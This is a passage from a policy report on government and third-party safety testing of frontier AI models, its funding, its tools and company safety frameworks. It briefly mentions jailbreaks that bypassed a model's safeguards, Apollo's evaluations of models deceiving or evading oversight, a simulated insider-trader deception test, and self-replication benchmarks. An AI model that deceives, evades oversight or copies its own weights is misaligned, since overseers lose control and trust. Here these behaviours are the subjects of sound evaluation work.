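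It is also debatable whether the models the companies had released by April were "next generation". Clifford had told MPs to expect models in 2024 that cost between 10 and 100 times as much as GPT-4. OpenAI had released an updated GPT-4 since the summit, but no successor on that scale. According to the committee's summary, Politico found that OpenAI had not yet given access to unreleased models, so the company could still do so later.

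The case against the companies rests on their public conduct. Sunak announced at an event they attended that they would work with governments on testing before release, and ministers repeated this for months. A company that had agreed only to a general principle could have said so at any point. Even after Politico's report, the companies did not publicly dispute that there had been an agreement. They had benefited from the publicity around a landmark deal, and it would reflect poorly on them to insist on a narrow reading of it once the government wanted to use it.

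On the public evidence, Anthropic probably fell short of the spirit of what it had let Sunak announce, because it released a leading model without giving the institute a chance to test it first. The same may be true of Meta, although it had made no promise in June 2023. The evidence against OpenAI is weaker. The government deserves some blame, because it described a loosely worded statement as a historic agreement and then refused to say which models it had tested. That secrecy is reasonable before a model is announced, since the name alone could reveal a company's plans, but much harder to justify once the model is on sale.

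### Access after the dispute

Access improved soon afterward. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, less than a month after the committee's report, it disclosed that the British institute had tested the model beforehand. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, according to TIME, including at least three frontier models before their public launch (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Ultra). Two people with knowledge of the Gemini test told the magazine that it had found no previously unknown significant risks.

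The legal position changed more slowly. Labour came to power in July 2024 after promising binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models. In January 2025 its government agreed with the committee that AI-specific legislation was needed and promised to consult on it shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). But in October 2025, when an MP asked about making pre-deployment testing mandatory, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the institute still worked "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. In the same answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that more than 30 models had been tested.

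Companies had come to want the institute to test their models, or at least did not want to exclude it. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In a parliamentary debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister said the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. This is weaker evidence than the Mythos test, because "engaged with" could mean anything from a phone call to a full evaluation.

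### What testing before release requires

The US AI Safety Institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The American institute had the advantage of being in the same country as the developers, but the British one had about ten times its budget. In April 2024 the two institutes had planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, but their first joint tests were of unreleased models.

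The first was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The institutes tested its abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and tried to break its safeguards. The second was o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The institutes tested it in the same three areas but did not test its safeguards. They ran separate, complementary tests, compared the results with those of models already available, and gave their findings to the developer before each release.

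In one American test, Claude acted as an agent and tried to improve other machine-learning models. It averaged 57% on a scale from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (the best improvement humans had achieved), against 48% for the best comparison model. o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, only four more than the best comparison model, which solved 35%. Because the challenges were public, solutions to some of them may have been in the training data. The institutes also found that jailbreaks could "routinely" get around the safeguards built into the version of Claude they tested, but Anthropic was still entitled to release the model and did so.

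Testing before release has to leave time to find problems, fix them and check the fixes. If testers have three weeks and discover a serious flaw at the end of the second, the developer has a week to correct it and nobody has time to check the correction. The institutes acknowledged that they had tested both models in a limited period with finite resources. Developers have a strong commercial reason to keep the period short. Neither the Bletchley statement nor the June promise set a minimum testing period. Executive Order 14409 later set a maximum of 30 days for voluntary early access.

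A developer can ease this pressure by announcing a model without releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The British institute published its findings six days after the announcement, when most potential users still had no access. This worked because Anthropic had its own reasons for holding the model back, but a company racing a rival to market would be less willing to wait.

A chat interface is enough for many tests of what a model knows. The British testers asked about harmless substitutes to avoid typing in secrets. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on working with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. This is a sensible way to measure capability, but it reveals less about safeguards, because a question about a harmless virus may not trigger them. Testers have to examine safeguards separately.

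Irving said that ruling out dangerous behavior with greater confidence would take far more resources, and that some of the necessary experiments could be done only inside the companies. In early 2025 his institute had neither the access nor the right expertise to look for dangers in the models' weights. He said it would ask for the weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

Testers may get an earlier version of a model than customers do, as ARC did with GPT-4. OpenAI gave both institutes early access to what it called a research version of o1. Results from such a version are useful as a warning, but they cannot establish how the finished product will behave, especially if the developer adds safeguards later.

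A model's name doesn't reliably show which version was tested. Anthropic released a model called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an upgrade under the same name in October. The British institute tested the first version, and the British and American institutes both tested the second. Without the second round of tests, a customer could have read that the government had tested "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and wrongly assumed that this included the newer, more capable model. An agreement on testing therefore has to specify which changes are large enough to require another test.

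The two institutes published their report on Claude on 19 November, four weeks after its release, and their report on o1 on 18 December, 13 days after its release. The developers and governments had the findings in time to act on them, but the first customers did not. This was still a clear improvement on the British institute's usual practice. According to TIME, the institute often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell whether testing before release had made any model safer.

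### Evaluators inside the companies

By late 2026 two companies had begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to resident bank examiners, whom supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

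OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

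These arrangements could solve several problems that the government institutes faced. An evaluator already inside the company can start work before the model is finished, instead of waiting to receive it a few weeks before launch. With enough access, the evaluator can follow a model through development, see which version the company releases, and run some of the experiments that Irving thought possible only at the companies. The evaluator can also examine how the company uses a model internally, which a test timed to the public release would miss.

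The publication terms are also better than those for METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, a post that OpenAI had to approve. Much will depend on how broadly each company interprets its right to redact. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if it pushed a critical report past the model's launch.

The comparison with bank examiners makes the new arrangements look stronger than they are. Examiners work for a public authority that can force a bank to open its books and change its conduct. METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them, and no law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to have evaluators on site.

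## Testing capacity: evaluators, money and test suites

Beth Barnes was METR's only member when she founded it in 2022, and by October 2026 it had six people working inside Anthropic. When governments began asking for tests of frontier models' dangerous capabilities in 2023, few organizations could do them, and most of those were small or inexperienced. Over the next year and a half, the evaluators expanded, Britain and the United States set up institutes, and donors paid for new tests. Anthropic still wrote in July 2024 that demand for good safety evaluations was outpacing the supply.

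### METR and Apollo Research

Barnes left OpenAI after three years as a researcher. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations and felt she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. By early 2024, a few months after separating from ARC, METR had 20 employees. In November 2026 its website listed 27 technical staff, not counting its leaders and its operations and policy teams.

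METR first worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government, and has since also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no money from these companies. The European AI Office does pay METR, for advice on assessing loss-of-control risks, but the contract provides only a small part of its income.

Apollo Research, which specializes in deception by AI systems, began work in London in May 2023. It grew from 7 to 15 staff in about eight months, according to Apollo Research (2024), and relied on seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts for its first-year funding. The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) hired Apollo to build tests for deception, and Apollo red-teamed OpenAI's fine-tuning service before launch. By December 2024, Apollo had hired five more people, tested OpenAI's o1 before release, and was starting to work with Amazon and Microsoft,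 according to its *18-month update* (2024).

Unlike METR, Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It cited "quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations as a reason, and said a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand (Apollo Research, 2026). Investors funded a new product business that sells software for monitoring AI coding agents. By May, evaluations had become the research team's second priority, behind studying how and why models come to scheme against their users or developers (*Apollo Research's Apollo Update May 2026*). Apollo still runs evaluations, and six of its evaluators took part in a four-month pilot at OpenAI that it described in November.

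Selling products could give Apollo a steadier income than grants, but it also creates a conflict of interest. Apollo wants to sell its monitoring software first to the businesses furthest ahead in building or using AI agents, and some of those may be developers whose models it evaluates. It has reserved a board seat for an independent director who may put its mission first. That protects the company's general purpose, but readers of a particular evaluation would learn more from being told whether the developer is also a customer.

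### Biosecurity and cybersecurity contractors

METR focused on autonomy partly because testing for it takes less specialized expertise than testing for biosecurity risks, Barnes told TIME. A machine-learning researcher can see whether a model has copied itself to another server, but it takes a biologist to judge whether its advice on growing a virus would work.

Much of this expertise came from firms that predated the policy steps of 2023. Gryphon Scientific, founded in 2005, had long advised the US government on the risks of research with dangerous pathogens. Its experts helped Anthropic with more than 150 hours of biological red-teaming before Britain's Taskforce hired the firm. Deloitte bought Gryphon's business in 2024. SecureBio, a nonprofit co-founded by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, built tests of practical virology knowledge and used them on several developers' models.

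In cybersecurity, Trail of Bits had been in business since 2012, mainly finding flaws in clients' software. Pattern Labs, founded in 2023, specialized in AI from the start and tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It changed its name to Irregular and in September 2025 announced that it had raised $80 million, several times what most nonprofit evaluators had raised. Its investors evidently expected AI security to be profitable, though that business includes defending AI systems as well as testing them.

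### The British institute

UK AISI had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The institute was opening an office in San Francisco to recruit and to work more closely with the US. It also built its own AI agents, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. It ranked in the top three on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. Good agents matter for testing because an evaluator with a poor one can mistake the agent's flaws for limits of the model.

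The AI Security Institute now has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, according to its *About* page. It is probably the largest public body that tests AI models.

### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) during the Bletchley Park summit and placed it inside NIST. NIST had long experience of measurement and good relations with industry, but no new money for the work the executive order had assigned it. Elham Tabassi, the institute's chief technology officer, admitted to TIME that neither NIST nor the wider field yet knew how to evaluate models systematically.

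In February 2024 the institute launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits, including METR and Apollo. Members helped develop guidelines for evaluation and red-teaming. The consortium gave NIST cheap access to experts it could not afford to hire, but it cannot replace a staff of independent testers because its members include most of the leading developers.

Congress gave the institute up to $10 million in March 2024, in a spending law that also cut NIST's overall budget by about a tenth, to roughly $1.46 billion. Most of NIST's budget supports laboratories and programs unrelated to AI. To spend more on testing models, agency leaders would have had to take money from other research.

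NIST had also considered paying outsiders to do some of the research. On 14 December 2023, six members of the House science committee, from both parties, wrote to the agency's director to complain that it had not publicly invited applications or explained how it would choose recipients. They also argued that AI safety researchers often cited one another and that their work had not faced enough outside criticism. NIST replied that it had made no awards and was exploring a competitive process.

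The members were right to want open competition, particularly for grants that could shape national testing standards. Their complaint about quality was harder to act on because, in a field this small, the people best qualified to review a proposal were likely to know the applicants or to be applying themselves. Stricter review would also have taken time, and NIST had only until July 2024 to produce the guidance the order required.

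Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The center kept the voluntary agreements with developers and the work on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also took on assessing foreign models and opposing regulation abroad that the administration considered burdensome.

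The center's position remained insecure. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, who had signed the 2023 letter, to put the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

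By November 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same Associated Press story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), calls the center "tiny" and says it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. If staff answer to political officials and publish nothing, outsiders have little way of knowing whether politics has influenced a test.

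### The money

Several figures below come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) and a 2025 call for proposals by Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The recent British figures come from the spending plans of DSIT, the department that houses UK AISI, and from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

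| Funder | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | April 2023 | £100 million | The Taskforce, at first mainly to build up British AI |
| Frontier Model Forum members and philanthropists | October 2023 | Over $10 million | AI Safety Fund, for safety research and independent evaluations |
| Open Philanthropy | November 2023 | Grants decided case by case | Benchmarks for AI agents |
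| US Congress | March 2024 | Up to $10 million | Setting up US AISI |
| Anthropic | July 2024 | Not announced | Evaluations developed by outside organizations |
| The Audacious Project | October 2024 | About $38 million | Canary, a testing project by METR and RAND |
| Open Philanthropy | Early 2025 | $0.2 million to $5 million per grant | Harder benchmarks, the science of evaluation, access for outside testers |
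| UK government | 2025/26 | £66 million | A year's budget for UK AISI |
| UK government | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million | UK AISI, at £60 million a year |
| UK government | October 2026 | A further £120 million | UK AISI's testing, research and technical standards |

The Audacious Project, a philanthropic collaboration housed at the conference organization TED, directed about $17 million of its $38 million to METR, a nonprofit. That single gift was larger than the sum Congress gave the American institute to start work. In May 2026 The Star put the American center's budget for the year at about $10 million, unchanged from 2024 before adjusting for inflation. UK AISI's £66 million was worth almost nine times as much.

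The industry fund was small for its corporate sponsors, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI's chief executive has said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million. A later round of grants drew over 100 proposals, so plenty of researchers were willing to do the work if they were paid.

Anthropic's program paid outside organizations to build tests for the risks in its own safety policy, including cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy, and offered them contact with its in-house experts. This contact would help evaluators understand what the company needed to measure. But the program let Anthropic decide which tests to pay for, and those tests might later determine how strictly it had to guard its own models. Evaluators would be more independent if the money came through a fund the developer did not control.

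Philanthropic money avoids that problem but can be unreliable. As of December 2024, Apollo typically had enough money to operate for about nine months and was looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year. Its leaders were spending much of their time fundraising, which left them less time for technical work and management.

### How Inspect works

In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. A test in Inspect is a "task", which combines a set of questions or assignments with a solver and a scorer. The solver controls how the model works on each one, and the scorer determines whether the model succeeded.

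Take the chatbot whose developer wants to know whether it could help attack a hospital. An evaluator might begin with a question about SSH, a common system for logging in to a computer remotely:

- Question: which port does SSH normally use?
- Correct answer: 22
- Solver: send the question to the model and collect its reply
- Scorer: check whether the reply contains "22"

A scorer that looks for "22" in a chatbot's answer passes "SSH uses port 22" and fails "port 21". It also passes "port 2222", so the evaluator would need a stricter scorer or a second model to grade the answers. If the chatbot gets 80 of 100 questions right, Inspect reports an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a rival's score of 84% may be higher only by chance.

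To test what the chatbot can do, the evaluator could put a long random password in a file on a mock hospital server and ask the model to find it. The new solver lets the model type commands and see the results, for up to 30 rounds, inside an isolated environment where the model cannot harm a real network. The scorer can still look only for the password, since the model has almost no chance of guessing it.

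Most of the elicitation happens in the solver. A model that could otherwise complete an assignment may fail it if the solver allows only one command, so a score is hard to interpret without a description of the solver. Inspect also records each attempt, so the evaluator can check whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because a tool was broken.

With Inspect, an evaluator can run the same task on another company's model by changing a single setting. Apollo built its own software in its first year but announced in November 2024 that it was adopting Inspect. UK AISI also released Inspect Evals that month, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests. METR later switched to Inspect from its own platform, and Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants to use Inspect. Shared software saves small organizations a lot of engineering and makes it easier for one team to repeat another's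 work.

Evaluators still have to design a good test. Apollo Research described its process in an early 2024 comment to NIST. Its researchers define the behavior they are worried about and how it could lead to harm. They then build varied scenarios that have only that behavior in common, rerun them with different wording, look for other explanations of the results, and invite outside criticism.

Apollo's simulated insider trader, which Britain's Taskforce presented at Bletchley Park, is an example. The model had a private scratchpad for its reasoning, and the researchers worried that the scratchpad might have prompted it to play a deceptive character. They reran the experiment without the scratchpad and reviewed their conclusions in light of the result. Good software makes it easy to rerun an experiment, but researchers still have to think of the alternative explanation to test.

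### Suites for the risks that governments named

The White House commitments and Biden's executive order listed risks but didn't specify how to test for them. By the spring of 2025, researchers had built public test suites for many of these risks.

| Risk in the policy texts | Test suite | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | LAB-Bench (FutureHouse, 2024) | Ordinary laboratory skills, such as planning experiments and reading DNA sequences |
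| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | WMDP (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and others, 2024) | Multiple-choice knowledge that could be a step toward misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Cybench (Stanford University, 2024) | 40 hacking challenges from public competitions |
| Harmful use of tools | AgentHarm (Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2024) | Whether an agent refuses harmful assignments, and whether it can complete them |
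| Self-replication | RepliBench (UK AISI, 2025) | Separate steps, such as obtaining computing power and copying model weights |
| Deception | Apollo's scheming evaluations (2024) | Whether a model deceives or evades oversight in pursuit of a goal |

METR also built a large collection of autonomy tasks, and in November 2024 it published RE-Bench, in which models and human experts attempt the same machine-learning research problems. RE-Bench helps evaluators judge whether AI could speed up AI research, and none of the 2023 texts had called for tests of this.

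Open Philanthropy's November 2023 call helped pay for benchmarks that developers and governments were using within about a year. The British and American institutes used LAB-Bench, Cybench and METR's tasks when they examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release.

Tests covered some risks better than others. The policy texts also named nuclear and radiological weapons, but a good public test for those would reveal secrets. Anthropic instead let the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, test Claude in a classified setting. Evaluators also had few tests of a model's ability to control physical systems. For bias, they could use benchmarks published before 2023, such as BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it.

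Many of the new suites tested skills that were easier than the dangerous ones. A model that does well on LAB-Bench could be a useful laboratory assistant without being able to help make a weapon. Open Philanthropy noted that Cybench does not test whether a model can discover the kind of previously unknown flaw that elite hackers look for. It also noted that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that the institutes used, only months after the benchmark came out. Open Philanthropy therefore wanted new tests that would challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. Such tests are expensive because someone has to pay those experts to write and attempt the problems.

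### Competition for staff

AI companies often want to hire the people who can test a frontier model well. UK AISI pays up to £145,000 a year outside its senior leadership, a high salary for the British civil service. According to The Star, many of its staff had given up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies to do what some called a "tour of duty". This has brought the institute excellent people, but such stints are temporary, and those who leave take their knowledge of its tests with them.

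Nonprofits had similar trouble. In its first year, Apollo lost some potential and existing staff to industry because it could not make firm offers fast enough or match the salaries they expected. Hiring had improved by December 2024, when Apollo reported that all five of its recent hires had been its first choices, though it still described its pay as uncompetitive. METR said in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that how much auditing it did itself would depend partly on its success in hiring, because it did not want to take people away from its research.

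Governments can get more testing done with a small number of experts by sharing them. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to exchange staff as well as test models jointly, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. But an exchange doesn't increase the total number of experts, and the American institute had few people to send.

### Should governments set standards or run the tests?

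The shortage of testers raised the question of whether a government should employ them to test models at all. In February 2024 Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty, a consultancy that had worked for Britain's Taskforce, argued that UK AISI should concentrate on setting standards for other governments and companies to follow. He feared it would end up "red teaming everything" and fall behind as new models appeared, according to The Guardian's *Marc Warner, CEO of London-based Faculty AI, sees new body as an international standard setter*. If the standards were good enough, he said, others could red-team models against them, which would be "much more scalable".

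Warner had a commercial interest, since Faculty could expect more work if private firms did the testing. But he was right that UK AISI could not test every model on the market, as the institute acknowledged that same month. The 16 models it evaluated in its first year covered the leading developers' flagships reasonably well, but were far too few to include every cheaper version and every update.

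Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made the opposite case before the institute existed. In *What should the UK’s £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?*, Clark (2023) proposed that the Taskforce concentrate on evaluating frontier models, looking for unknown capabilities and exploring whether dangerous ones were possible. He warned that the essay might not reflect Anthropic's views. Standards work best for dangers people already know how to look for, so somebody also has to examine new models without relying on a set list of tests. A government team may be better placed to do this than a contractor paid to complete a checklist.

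Warner's plan also came too early. "The evals are not ready," METR's Chris Painter told TIME early in 2024. A detailed standard written then would have officially endorsed immature methods. The institute needed to run tests, and see some of them fail, before it could tell others how to run them.

Another difficulty is secrecy. Apollo told NIST that red-teamers must keep their methods from developers, but a standard precise enough for any company to follow would reveal some of those methods. Examination boards handle this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the questions secret. AI testers could do the same, but somebody would have to write new questions for each round and keep them secure.

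A standard also needs somebody to enforce it. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI and has founded an institute to promote independent audits, said in January 2026 that nobody was forcing companies to work with outside experts. "They kind of write their own rules," he told Fortune (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). He overstated this slightly, since the EU's AI Act already imposed testing duties, but a British standard in 2024 would have had no similar law to support it.

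Warner's approach makes more sense once the testing methods have settled and a law requires companies to use them. Government testers could then focus on the newest models and on tests that need classified knowledge, while accredited private firms handled routine cases. METR had a similar division of labor in mind when it said its main aim was to develop the science and that it wanted to design evaluation protocols governments, companies or other nonprofits could run.

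UK AISI has kept testing models itself. It also released Inspect, which gave others the tools to test models, without prescribing which tests to run. The £120 million that the Treasury announced in October 2026 is for testing new systems and developing technical standards.

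## Whether policy caused the demand

Most of the public institutes, test suites and large grants for frontier model testing date from after July 2023, so it is natural to credit that year's policies. The argument runs as follows:

- Before July 2023, hardly anyone expected developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or let outsiders do so.
- The White House commitments, the executive order and the Bletchley Park summit made such testing expected.
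- Testing organizations and money followed.
- Without the policies, they would not have come.

Dates can support the claims about what came before and after July 2023, but not claims about what would have happened without the policies. The argument that policy caused the demand fails if developers and donors were going to pay for the testing anyway.

### What developers were already doing

White House officials acknowledged from the start that some of the companies were already doing some of what they had promised, according to *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023). Most already red-teamed their models internally. The new commitment, made by all seven, was to let outside experts test their systems before release.

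At least one company had announced similar plans months earlier. On 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organization evaluate its models. Anthropic gave no firm date for these plans, but it announced them two months before AI executives met Biden and Harris to discuss commitments.

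OpenAI had gone beyond plans by sharing a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. The board had to approve any model above a certain capability level before either company could release it, and GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. In an update for the Bletchley summit, OpenAI (2023) listed the risks for which outsiders had tested GPT-4: weapons, cyberattacks, tool use and self-replication. These are four of the five areas in the White House commitments. OpenAI wrote the update after signing the commitments and may have arranged its account to match them, but its March technical report had already described much of the same work. The most likely explanation for the overlap is that the White House, which had been negotiating the text with the companies since May, took its list partly from them.

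In the spring of 2023, some developers were already testing their models, but few people expected the whole industry to do so. If Amazon or Meta had skipped outside tests for self-replication then, a critic could not have accused them of breaking a promise. By August, a critic could have made that accusation, though it would have been open to dispute.

### One company before and after

OpenAI's update is also a rare record of what one company did before and after signing. OpenAI had published two system cards, which describe a new system's risks and limitations, before the commitments (for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4), and it published two more in the following months (for DALL-E 3 and GPT-4's vision features). The practice therefore began before the commitments, though they may have made it harder to stop.

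OpenAI's testing of DALL-E 3, an image generator, for weapons risks is more likely to have been an effect of policy. Red-teamers checked whether the model could produce diagrams or visual instructions that would help someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which OpenAI described as "within the scope of our voluntary commitments". They found minimal risk, partly because the model was inaccurate on these subjects. An image generator is not an obvious source of weapons advice, so OpenAI might have skipped the test without the commitments. But it had run similar tests on GPT-4 without any such promise, and may have applied the same procedure to DALL-E 3.

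### Testers and money

Several of the organizations that benefited from the new interest in testing were at work before July 2023, including METR's team, Trail of Bits, Gryphon Scientific and Apollo. The British government had announced its first £100 million in April.

Policy created the government institutes by definition, and one government's example probably led others to follow. Seven more countries set up institutes within about two years of the Bletchley summit, according to Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*: the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. So many governments seem unlikely to have chosen the same kind of body at the same time without the summit. But Rachovitsa calls the British institute the only well-resourced one, so the institutes added less testing than their number suggests.

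The evidence that policy prompted private funding is mixed. Four companies launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after promising the White House that they would set up or join such a body, and the forum announced its AI Safety Fund shortly before the summit. The policies probably affected at least the timing. Open Philanthropy called for benchmark proposals in the same month as the summit, probably too soon for the summit to have prompted the call. The White House commitments could have prompted it, however.

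### ChatGPT as a common cause

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Both could have increased demand for testing without government action, but they also helped produce the policies. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman write in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, that ChatGPT heightened concern that the government's light-touch approach might not be enough, and that Britain responded with the institute and the summit. A week after the summit, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT's release "a breakthrough moment for humanity" in the Commons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

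If ChatGPT alarmed ministers and they then put pressure on companies, policy was still a cause of the testing. Policy would be irrelevant only if the companies would have responded to the new models in the same way without that pressure. This is quite plausible for Anthropic. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, its chief executive attributed the company's safety policy to the difficulty of measuring AI risks, and stressed how fast AI was improving. There is much less evidence that Amazon or Meta was moving in the same direction on its own.

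Testing continued after President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The American institute kept its voluntary agreements with developers, and by mid-2026 METR was getting deeper access to OpenAI's models than it had ever had to GPT-4. However, the companies' voluntary commitments were still in place, and European and Californian rules were on the way, so the revocation shows only that the demand, once it existed, could survive without the order.

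The Trump administration's own return to testing is better evidence for the importance of the models, because it followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos.

### The company safety frameworks

The hardest case is the safety framework, a company's written plan for what it will do if tests show that a model has become dangerous. A framework creates demand for testing directly, because the company needs tests to know whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

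METR, then called ARC Evals, explained in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) how a responsible scaling policy might deal with biological weapons. The developer would regularly test its models for the ability to help build them. It would not deploy a model with that ability, even internally, unless it could reliably prevent its use for this purpose. If the developer could not protect the model's weights from theft, it would also stop developing models with the same ability until its security improved.

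Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy, with safety levels loosely based on the US government's rules for handling dangerous biological materials. It placed Claude 2, then its best model, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it had a 50% success rate on a list of tasks related to autonomous replication. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models.

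OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared three months later. According to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the company would rate each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It would release only models rated medium or below, and would stop developing a model if it could not bring the risk below critical.

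Meanwhile, the British government was asking companies for their safety policies. In the table, the start of the talks comes from UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), and the date of Anthropic's letter comes from the company's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023).

| Date in 2023 | Developers and evaluators | Governments |
|---|---|---|
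| 8 March | Anthropic says it plans to commit to capability thresholds | |
| 21 July | Seven companies sign the White House commitments | The White House announces them, with no thresholds |
| 4 September | | Britain begins formal talks with companies about the summit |
| September | | Donelan asks companies to publish their safety policies |
| 19 September | Anthropic's policy takes effect | |
| 26 September | ARC Evals publishes its explanation of the idea | |
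| 5 October | Anthropic answers the British questions by letter | |
| 27 October | Six companies publish their replies | Britain publishes its own guide |
| 18 December | OpenAI publishes its framework | |

### The British request and the replies

The government asked seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to describe their policies in nine areas of safety. All but Inflection had published replies by 27 October, and Inflection's was later added to the others on the government's website. Donelan told MPs that ministers had "secured the publication" of the policies. That claim is fair, but a company can answer such a request by describing what it already does.

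On the same day, the government published its own guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which grouped 42 practices under the nine headings. Six headings came from the White House commitments. The government added the other three, on misuse, training data and "responsible capability scaling", its name for setting risk thresholds in advance and preparing to pause if safeguards were not ready. It called the guide a "potential menu" for companies and did not require them to follow it.

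The guide was much more specific about outside testing than the White House text was. It recommended giving evaluators enough time, the ability to fine-tune models, and access to versions without safeguards. The government thanked several organizations for contributing, including ARC, which had been unable to fine-tune GPT-4. Officials probably learned some of these details from evaluators, though the guide does not record who suggested what. The government also described the market for third-party audits as "currently nascent" and predicted that it would grow as more companies adopted the practice.

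Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a group of 15 researchers, quickly scored six of the replies against the guide. They gave each company two points for every practice its policy clearly met, one for every practice it might meet and none for the rest, for a maximum of 84. At least two people checked each score. Anthropic came first with 82%, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (both 75%), OpenAI (74%), Amazon (58%) and Meta (48%). About one point separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so their order means little.

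Only Anthropic had published a policy on capability scaling. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were still preparing theirs, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished one. None of the six companies followed the practice of inviting outsiders to examine training data. All of them followed the practice of conducting safety research, and the researchers thought this might mean the government had worded that practice too broadly.

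The scores provide little evidence of whether the British request changed anything. They cover documents published on a single day, with no earlier scores for comparison, and the companies had seen the guide before its publication. Anthropic also did well on one idea in the guide because it had already adopted that idea when Britain included it. But the guide was more than a copy of Anthropic's policy. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a follow-up comparison from a think tank, found that the policy fell short of several important British recommendations on scaling.

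### Who borrowed from whom?

The evidence suggests that the idea of thresholds began with evaluators and developers. The White House text contained no thresholds, so the companies could not have taken the idea from it. Anthropic had announced its plan in March, and in September it credited the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, which gave the British government direct access to one of the main people behind the idea.

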